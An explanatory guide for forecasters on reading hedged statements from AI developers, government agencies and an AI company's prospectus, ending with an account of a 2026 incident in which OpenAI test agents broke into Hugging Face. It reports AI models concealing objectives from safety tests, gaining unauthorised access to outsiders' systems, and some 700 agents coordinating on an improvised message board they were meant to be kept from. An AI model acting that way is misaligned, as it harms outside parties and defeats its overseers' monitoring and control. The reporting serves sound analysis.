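AI developers had privately told the US government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematical methods that keep data secret) now in use. On 2 December 2026, US agencies published two statements about these discoveries. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned of "a significant threat". In the other, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two,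 according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

1. What would make the statement false? The three agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. An attack that worked at once on a few targets would not contradict them, and neither would one that worked on everybody in 2028. The NSA's warning is even harder to refute, because it counted the discoveries together with the existing worry about quantum computers. It could be true even if the discoveries were minor. The two statements are therefore compatible.
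2. What question does it leave unanswered? Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, gives a good example. NIST, the body that sets US civilian cryptography standards, announced that it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its newest standards. But Anthropic had published a separate paper on cryptography that week, and NIST appeared to mean that paper. It did not mention the private discoveries that people were worried about.
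3. Does it concern the present or the future? The three agencies gave their "current assessment". A forecaster whose question closes in June needs to know what they expect by June.
4. Was a stronger sentence available? The agencies could have written that nobody can use the discoveries to read protected data, and they didn't. The best comparison is with something the same speaker wrote earlier, because it shows how firmly that speaker writes when the facts allow it.

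It is best to read a spokesperson's hedges in the original text. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the NSA's statement that the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptographic systems". The word "broken" is also ambiguous. Soghoian quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's warning that people in his field define it differently from most people. They often call a system broken if any attack beats its intended level of security, even an attack too slow for anyone to carry out.

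### What the common hedges commit a speaker to

| Hedge | What the speaker has claimed | What could still be true | A stronger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that..." | The speaker knows of no evidence | Nobody looked, or the people who know can't talk | "We tested for it in these ways and did not find it" |
| "No immediate threat" | Serious harm is not about to happen | Serious harm within months | "An attack would cost at least $10 billion" |
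| "We may slow down" | Slowing down is possible | The company never slows down | "We will not release the model until it passes this test" |
| "As is standard practice" | Other companies do something similar | This company had an unusual reason | "We would do the same with a harmless model" |
| "Out of caution" | The company acted without claiming that it had to | Its test results were alarming, or the step was convenient anyway | "We found nothing in testing that required this" |

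The phrase "standard practice" can be accurate and still mislead, as in Anthropic's reply to Fortune about Mythos. Many companies give new products to a few early customers, but Anthropic then held the model back from general release. A speaker who says "out of caution", or "we treat it as reached" in a system card, is describing only a decision.

A spokesperson can truthfully say there is "no evidence" of a danger whether the developer tested for it well, poorly or not at all, so how much the statement should lower a forecast depends on how likely the testing was to find the danger. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer's test would catch that ability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the forecast to about 2%. If the test would catch it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the forecast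 to about 15%. If nobody tested, the forecast stays at 20%.

On 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The developers had not published their findings, so most outside experts had almost nothing to examine. Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The experts' statement was correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it that AI was nowhere near cracking encryption.

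### What "may" and "likely" mean to different people

Words such as "may" and "could" cause misunderstandings even when everyone is honest. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates, learned this in 1951, when his board described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

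Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed giving probability words fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin around it. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things that might happen but to which they could not assign odds. In his example, an analyst looking at aerial photographs of a new airfield could state its location as a fact and call it "almost certainly" military, but could say only that it was "possible" the other side would lengthen the runways. Similarly, a company that says "we may slow down" is calling a slowdown possible without giving odds.

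Kent's colleagues never fully adopted his numbers. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of how intelligence staff understood expressions of probability, found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. Wark pointed out that "may", "could" and "we believe", which AI developers often use, also convey probability, though less directly.

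Readers often misjudge probability words even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. People's answers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended. In an earlier experiment, Budescu's team found large errors even among readers who had the panel's definitions in front of them. Putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence worked better.

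If people read AI developers' statements the same way, they will find "very unlikely" more alarming than the writer meant and "very likely" less alarming. Developers' press offices rarely define these words. If a spokesperson gives no number, the forecaster should write down a range of probabilities. For "could" or "may", the range should be so wide that the word hardly changes the forecast.

### The replies to Axios about unreleased models

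*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models, and both companies replied.

An Anthropic spokesperson began, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is hard to dispute, since few people think that confining a model removes all danger. It is a mild admission, because Anthropic uses such models itself, but readers can't learn from it whether any current model is unsafe. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models, which could be true even if the company failed to meet that responsibility.

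Axios then replaced some words with an ellipsis. Those words could have been a denial or a platitude, so forecasters should not infer much from what the quotation lacks.

The spokesperson then said Anthropic had made clear that it "may slow down or hold back", even at a cost to itself. Taken literally, this is a claim about what Anthropic has said before, and "may" doesn't commit it to anything. Until February 2026, the company had unilateral commitments to pause, which a spokesperson could have cited. After that change of policy, we would expect a spokesperson to say "may" whatever the state of the unreleased models, so the word is very little evidence about them.

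Axios paraphrased the most useful part of the reply, in which Anthropic said that, to improve security, it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The delay either happened or didn't, and a delay at that stage probably cost money. A reporter could ask which model it was and how long the delay lasted.

The reporter only paraphrases OpenAI's reply, which was that it had adopted new safety requirements that "could slow the pace of model releases". Forecasters can check whether OpenAI had adopted the requirements. The claim that these "could" slow releases would be true even if releases never slowed. But "could" may be the reporter's word, and OpenAI may have said something firmer, so there is no point in parsing the phrase further.

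In the quotes Axios printed, neither company denied that its employees had these fears. This is slight evidence that the fears are common. The evidence would be stronger if companies usually discussed internal disagreements with reporters, or if Axios had printed the replies in full.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement about the discoveries behind the agencies' warnings. Forecasters can read the whole text, so its wording deserves closer attention.

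The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", which is an admission about systems in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier findings, an attack on a new signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic wrote then that these attacks "do not currently affect any production systems", a sentence it did not repeat in December. This difference between the two texts is much better evidence than any adjective in either that the later findings are more serious.

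The companies added that the weaknesses "have always existed". That is true of every flaw in mathematics, and it doesn't show who else has found these. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them.

The firmest claim is that the findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards", the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It is not hedged with a "may", and a cryptographer could embarrass both companies by extending the findings to those standards. Forecasters can give the claim real weight, but it covers only these findings, not any from the next model.

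By contrast, "they aren't an immediate threat to the public" leaves both "immediate" and "the public" undefined. If VandeHei is right that the companies could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, the sentence may still be true, because few attackers have that much. "The public" might also exclude the governments that a rich attacker would target first. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so somebody could copy a message today and do the harm in 2029. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement to strongly suggest that a "cryptography apocalypse is not imminent". That is a fair reading of "immediate", but the statement offers only the companies' word to support it.

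Their own plans are more informative. They had planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027 and to finish the critical systems earlier. This suggests that they think waiting some months is tolerable but waiting several years is too risky. They may be hurrying partly to set an example, since both had publicly endorsed the government's advice.

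The companies did not say whether they had paused their research, although The New York Times had reported two days earlier that both had done so at the NSA's request. They wrote that they "test our models' cryptographic capabilities", called this "best practice in cryptography", and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. All of this could be true even if the research had stopped in October, because the companies described a general habit and argued against slowing down. Many readers would still conclude that the work was continuing.

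Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work. One said Anthropic had done so since October. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the accounts of a request. The exact words of any such denial matter, because an agency could truthfully deny slowing AI even if it had asked for a pause in one field.

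A pause seems to me more likely than not, mainly because of the separate reports. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because they said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and might have left out the subject whether or not they had paused.

### Whether wording gives a liar away

Forecasters should be careful about going further and treating evasive phrasing as a sign of lying. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested whether wording can reveal deception among executives discussing their quarterly results. They had nearly 30,000 transcripts from 2003 to 2007, according to The Economist (2010). They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious enough correction to its accounts. They then built statistical models from categories of words that psychologists had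 linked to deception, and tested them on calls they had not used to build them.

The models beat random guessing by 6% to 16%. They did at least as well as models based on accounting data, though Zakolyukina (2012) describes the ability of earlier accounting-based models as "modest". Deceptive executives referred more to general knowledge and used fewer mildly positive words. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. Most people listen for other signs, and a forecaster who suspects every "may" and trusts enthusiasm could easily misjudge who is being deceptive.

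Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 calls are deceptive, and that the best model flags 66% of deceptive calls and 34% of honest ones. It would flag 66 deceptive calls and 306 honest ones, so a flag would raise the chance that a call is deceptive from 10% to about 18%. At the lower end of the range, where a model flags 56% of deceptive calls and 44% of honest ones, a flag would raise the chance only to about 12%.

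This can still be useful to an investor who ranks thousands of companies, because small advantages add up over many bets, but a forecaster reading one quotation can't average over many cases. The models also had long stretches of speech to work with, whereas a press quotation may be 20 words that several people have edited. Nobody has shown that the same word patterns carry over from executives discussing earnings to press officers discussing dangerous models. The labels were imperfect too, since some executives who lied were never caught and others made honest mistakes in their accounts.

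### Innocent reasons to hedge

Lawyers weaken true statements as well as false ones. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may" whenever a prediction could turn out wrong. If a company's lawyers insist on a hedge in every statement, the hedge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives forecasters no evidence about whether a particular statement is true.

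The company may also be unsure. Its researchers can know that a weakness exists without knowing how much an attack would cost, and an honest spokesperson would then have to be vague about the threat. In that case, the hedge is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, and a forecaster who reads it as concealment will be too confident that the news is bad.

Press officers often don't know the results they are asked about. Few people may have access to them, and a reporter may want an answer within the hour. Suppose a press officer who knew the results would hedge 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and a hedge would raise a 20% forecast of danger to 43%. If there is only an even chance that the officer knew, and an officer who didn't know would hedge 90% of the time whether or not the danger were real, the ratio falls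 to 1.5 and the forecast rises only to 27%. Before reading much into a hedge, it is therefore worth finding out whether the person who wrote it had seen the results.

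## Reading warnings made under legal liability

Lawyers often soften press statements, but they add warnings to a prospectus, the document a company uses to offer its shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, compared with 15,600 in Meta's from 2012. Danger to the public explains only part of the difference. Few people think the products of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, threaten humanity, yet its risk factors ran to 50,400 words.

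### Why lawyers warn of everything

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. The SEC asks them to be concise and discourages generic warnings, but the threat of lawsuits encourages long, generic ones. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a buyer who sues over a material omission need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and can recover up to the offering price of the shares. Adding an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing, but Anthropic, whose offering raised more than $81 billion, could in principle lose billions by omitting a material one.

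A company takes less legal risk by omitting a danger from its reports once its shares are trading than by omitting it from the prospectus. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule. It noted that Section 11, which covers the prospectus, does create liability for leaving out material facts the company was required to disclose. A danger's absence from a prospectus is therefore better evidence that the developer did not consider it material than its absence from a later quarterly report.

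Warnings also protect a company's optimistic predictions. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over predictions that come with meaningful cautionary language. But it excludes statements made in connection with a first public offering, so Anthropic had to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed. Under that doctrine, a court can dismiss a claim about a failed prediction if the company gave specific enough warnings with the prediction. Neither protection covers false statements about the past or present. Anthropic predicted in its filing that AI would transform the economy more than electricity did, so its lawyers had a good reason to describe in detail how that might go wrong.

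Exaggerating a danger carries much less legal risk than understating it. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a retailer claimed that a company had written an overly gloomy prospectus to discourage the retailer from buying shares. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because only people who had bought or sold shares could sue under the anti-fraud rule. Investors who are scared off by a prospectus therefore can't sue under that rule, and those who buy anyway seldom complain if the danger doesn't materialize.

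A general warning of catastrophe in a prospectus therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Fortune (2026) wrote in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose risks, perhaps existential ones, when they went public. Since reporters could predict the warning seven weeks ahead, forecasters learn little from its appearance. The SEC did not vouch for the text either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

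### What researchers have found in risk factors

Some risk factors do inform readers. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) studied annual reports from the years after the SEC made the risk factor section compulsory in 2005. Companies facing more risk disclosed more of it, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. The disclosures were also associated with how much the companies' shares later moved. These findings are averages across companies, so a forecaster can't use them to tell which of one company's warnings to believe.

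Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) came closer to answering that in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. They used software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in the risk factors of thousands of annual reports, then divided the count by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk. By this measure, a sentence that gives the date of a break-in or names the company affected scores above zero, unlike a sentence about harm to humanity.

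*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined changes in US companies' quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies mostly copy their previous filing, so they usually have a reason when they change it. The researchers measured how much each company had altered its text, then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot. For changes in the risk factors, this strategy earned up to 1.88% a month, the largest effect they reported. Share prices barely moved when the filings came out, which suggests that most investors had not compared the versions.

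All three papers measure what matters to shareholders, and a danger to the public can be large without hurting the company's share price. Their results still support reading a 69,800-word document selectively, skipping passages a rival could have copied word for word and concentrating on what is specific to the company and what is new since the last version.

Forecasters can compare the final text of a company's first prospectus with its earlier drafts, since there is no prospectus from the year before. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

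### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

The table sorts the main AI warnings by how much they could move a forecast.

| Warning | Type | Value to a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | General | Almost none |
| AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale" | General | Almost none |
| Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | General | Little; it concerns the size of a loss, not its probability |
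| People "within our organization" have raised concerns about catastrophe | Specific, but already public | Little |
| The most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help weapon-makers | Specific | Some, for questions about capability |
| Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Specific | Some, as a reason to trust future safety tests less |
| Four models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests | Specific | Considerable, for questions about accidents |

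The existential warning deserves the least weight, although it drew the most attention. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere, which would be true even if the company thought the concerns were silly. Amodei had already gone much further by giving his own probability that AI destroys humanity, and the reported passages of the prospectus include no such figure. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", while the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Both judgements are fair, since prospectuses rarely contain warnings this strong and Anthropic usually gives stronger ones.

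The warning about measurement is more useful. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The first claim describes something that has already happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes a firmer sentence from a version Reuters saw in September, in which models' possible awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

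Six months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two statements are compatible because they concern different times and the later one also covers future models. But a forecaster should give the next such conclusion less weight, because Anthropic's tests are now less likely to catch a hidden harmful tendency.

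The break-ins are the best evidence in the filing because they happened. Mills describes one in which a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Forecasters should therefore raise their probability that a model under test will damage an outsider's system much more than their probability that a model will deliberately escape human control.

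ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its best models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. In its April system card, Anthropic had called catastrophic risks low, but that judgement also took its safeguards into account. The filing doesn't contradict the card because its warning is about capability alone. The card's tests are a better guide to how large that capability is.

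Forecasters should also be careful about what they infer from omissions in the filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic lists harms to the public only as possible costs to itself. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. A harm that falls entirely on people outside the company may not be material to investors, so its absence is poor evidence that Anthropic thinks it unlikely. Anthropic also didn't disclose what it spends on safety research, although it had said in September that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week.

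### When "could happen" means "has happened"

A company's warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In July 2019, the SEC accused Facebook of doing this. By the SEC's account, Facebook discovered in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data, but for more than two years it told investors only that someone "may" misuse such data. It also told reporters investigating the consultancy that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges.

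Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, brought a similar case over an internal memo. In early 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. According to the shareholders' complaint, Google's legal and policy staff warned in the memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the central claims proceed. Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

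Courts disagree about whether a warning that something could happen implies that it hasn't happened yet. In 2015, in a case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors read risk factors as statements about the future, not about the present. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's home city of San Francisco, takes the stricter view that such a warning can mislead investors if the harm has already occurred.

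A bare "could" from such a company is therefore mild evidence that the event has not yet happened. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that it has. If the company would write only "could" 40% of the time when the event had happened and 95% of the time when it hadn't, the chance falls to about 15%. It shouldn't fall much further, because Facebook and Alphabet also had lawyers and still described events as possibilities after they had happened.

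Since these cases, lawyers have had good reason to add "have in the past" to almost any warning. ABC News quotes Anthropic as conceding that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This admits at least one past failure, but it would be true even if the only failure was a user getting Claude to swear. An admission is more informative when it includes a number, a date or a description that a lawyer could not have copied from another company's filing.

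### Three versions in 15 days

Anthropic revised one of its risk factors twice before the sale, and the changes contained more new information than the warning about humanity. They concern the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for compressing two years of AI progress into one, which is met only if automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

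| Filed | Noticing an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | It has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | Same admission | Anthropic has "met this threshold" |

Within a week, the wording in the first column of warnings changed from a hypothetical to an admission. The second change is more valuable, and it shows why the same word can deserve different weights in different documents. "May" in a press statement usually means very little, but Anthropic's lawyers had no need to add "may imminently meet" to a prospectus that was already public. Suppose a forecaster had given a 15% chance that Anthropic would announce by the end of the year that it had met the threshold. If the company would add those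 words 70% of the time when such an announcement was coming and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 14, and the forecast would have risen to 71% eight days before Anthropic made the announcement.

Rijo (2026) noted the new sentence the day after Anthropic filed it, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article mainly about revenue. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a forecaster who read only the company's public statements on safety would have missed it.

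Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because under the policy the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in pace.

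METR had checked the evidence about past progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had written that early indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported on 5 November that METR, in a separate analysis, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

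Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the November determination in the same way. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

Anthropic had a motive to overstate this danger, since Mowshowitz reads AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan. But investors who bought shares relying on the claim could sue if it was false. The claim is partly an opinion, and under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare* (2015), a company can be liable for an opinion in a prospectus if it didn't believe the opinion or if it left out facts and so misled investors about the opinion's basis. Because Anthropic could be liable for either overstating or understating the danger, this warning is more credible than one about extinction. Forecasters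 should use it to revise their estimates of how soon more capable models will arrive, and should revise their forecasts of harm only as far as that change in timing affects them.

### Whether the warnings bind anyone

A common criticism of such warnings is that they don't oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic can tell investors that its models may outpace its safety measures and still launch another model the next week. The Straits Times quotes the company as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Meeting the research threshold didn't force a pause either. Anthropic describes the policy as "a voluntary framework", and Zinner notes that the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally following the policy's more demanding recommendations for the industry.

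A prospectus exposes its authors to lawsuits in a way that an essay doesn't. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) makes this contrast in its headline, which continues "Now It Has to Tell the SEC". One hazard Anthropic lists is that people may use its public statements about AI risks against it in litigation.

The reply is right that liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate about how many of its models broke into other people's systems, but the critics are right that it gives the company no reason to act on the warning once investors have read it. A forecaster should therefore use the filing's factual admissions to estimate what the models can do, and look elsewhere for evidence of safeguards.

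### Other laws on developers' statements

Most of a developer's statements about danger are not in a prospectus, and several newer laws apply to them.

| Law | Largest penalty | Cost of overstating a danger | Cost of understating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities Act, for a prospectus | What buyers paid for the shares | Very low, unless the danger is also a selling point | Very high |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Low | Low |
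| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Low | Low, but discovery is more likely |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | High in answers to the regulator | High in answers to the regulator |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Low, unless it misleads customers about the product | Moderate |

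California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate the risk or play it down. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer that exaggerates how much its model helps human hackers may therefore fall outside the ban. SB 53 adds little credibility to claims about cyber skill, where the commercial temptation to overstate is strongest.

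New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also penalises false statements, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. A company that has filed a dated report with the state will find it harder to publicly deny the incident later.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion by Rijo's figures, so a fine of 3% of that would be roughly $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. But signatories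 send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. The Act therefore does more to keep these reports truthful, which forecasters can't read, than to keep press statements truthful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on an old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency can compare internal records with what the companies told customers, so a false assurance about safeguards is riskier than it was a year ago. The inquiry also gives both companies a reason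 to volunteer less, because any admission may become evidence. While the inquiry lasts, a forecaster should infer less from their silence about incidents and give more weight to any incident they disclose voluntarily.

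## Weighing employees' accounts and revised company accounts: the Hugging Face intrusion

A company usually has to describe a serious incident several times, and its later accounts may contain things it left out of the first. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By early October, both companies, three outside investigators, journalists and OpenAI employees had all added information about the intrusion.

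### The accounts in order

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems and that the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July and updated its statement a week later. Two OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and Willison (2026) set out the events they described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

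On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Some of September's accounts came from people OpenAI had not authorised to talk. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) covered an earlier incident that the company had kept quiet. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described further cases that OpenAI volunteered. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) drew partly on internal emails.

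| Date | Who spoke | What they said | Who set the limits | What some people at OpenAI already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An unknown AI system had broken in | Hugging Face, which was still investigating | Agents under test had taken over an internal service; nobody had linked them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | OpenAI | An alert on 27 June; signs in May |
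| 28 July | OpenAI | Agents had used accounts on four other services; it had found nothing else as severe | OpenAI | The same |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI staff | The trouble went back to May | OpenAI | The alert and the May sighting, both absent from Willison's timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen signs in May and an alert in June | OpenAI | Two employees' emailed warnings; by some employees' account, the wiki incident |
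| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 attacked | OpenAI chose the period and could redact | Events before and after that period |
| Early September | Unnamed employees, then OpenAI | Agents had taken over pages of a German wiki | Reporters and their sources, then OpenAI | Employees said they had known for weeks |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six more incidents | OpenAI | The earliest dated from the previous October |
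| 29 September | Unnamed employees | Executives had ignored warnings | The employees and The New York Times | The emails, for months |

The last column relies heavily on what OpenAI later admitted, so people at the company may have known more.

### What changed

On 21 July, OpenAI blamed "a combination of OpenAI models" without saying how many agents were involved, so a reader could easily have pictured a few programs. Hugging Face gave a better idea of the scale in its notice, which mentioned a swarm and more than 17,000 recorded events. The outside investigators started with about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did, and had about 1,300 by their third visit. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

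An "agent" is one running copy of a model. Only two models seem to have taken part, and about 95% of the agents were copies of one that OpenAI used only for research. "Two models" and "700 agents" are therefore both correct, and a forecaster comparing accounts should check whether the speaker is counting models or agents.

OpenAI also later gave an earlier date for the first warning sign. On 21 July, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of an alert on 19 July, but OpenAI's technical report described earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents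 had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

The two speakers at Black Hat traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026). Three weeks after the conference, OpenAI dated the first known case of an agent misusing the internal service to 20 April, in a table at the back of the technical report.

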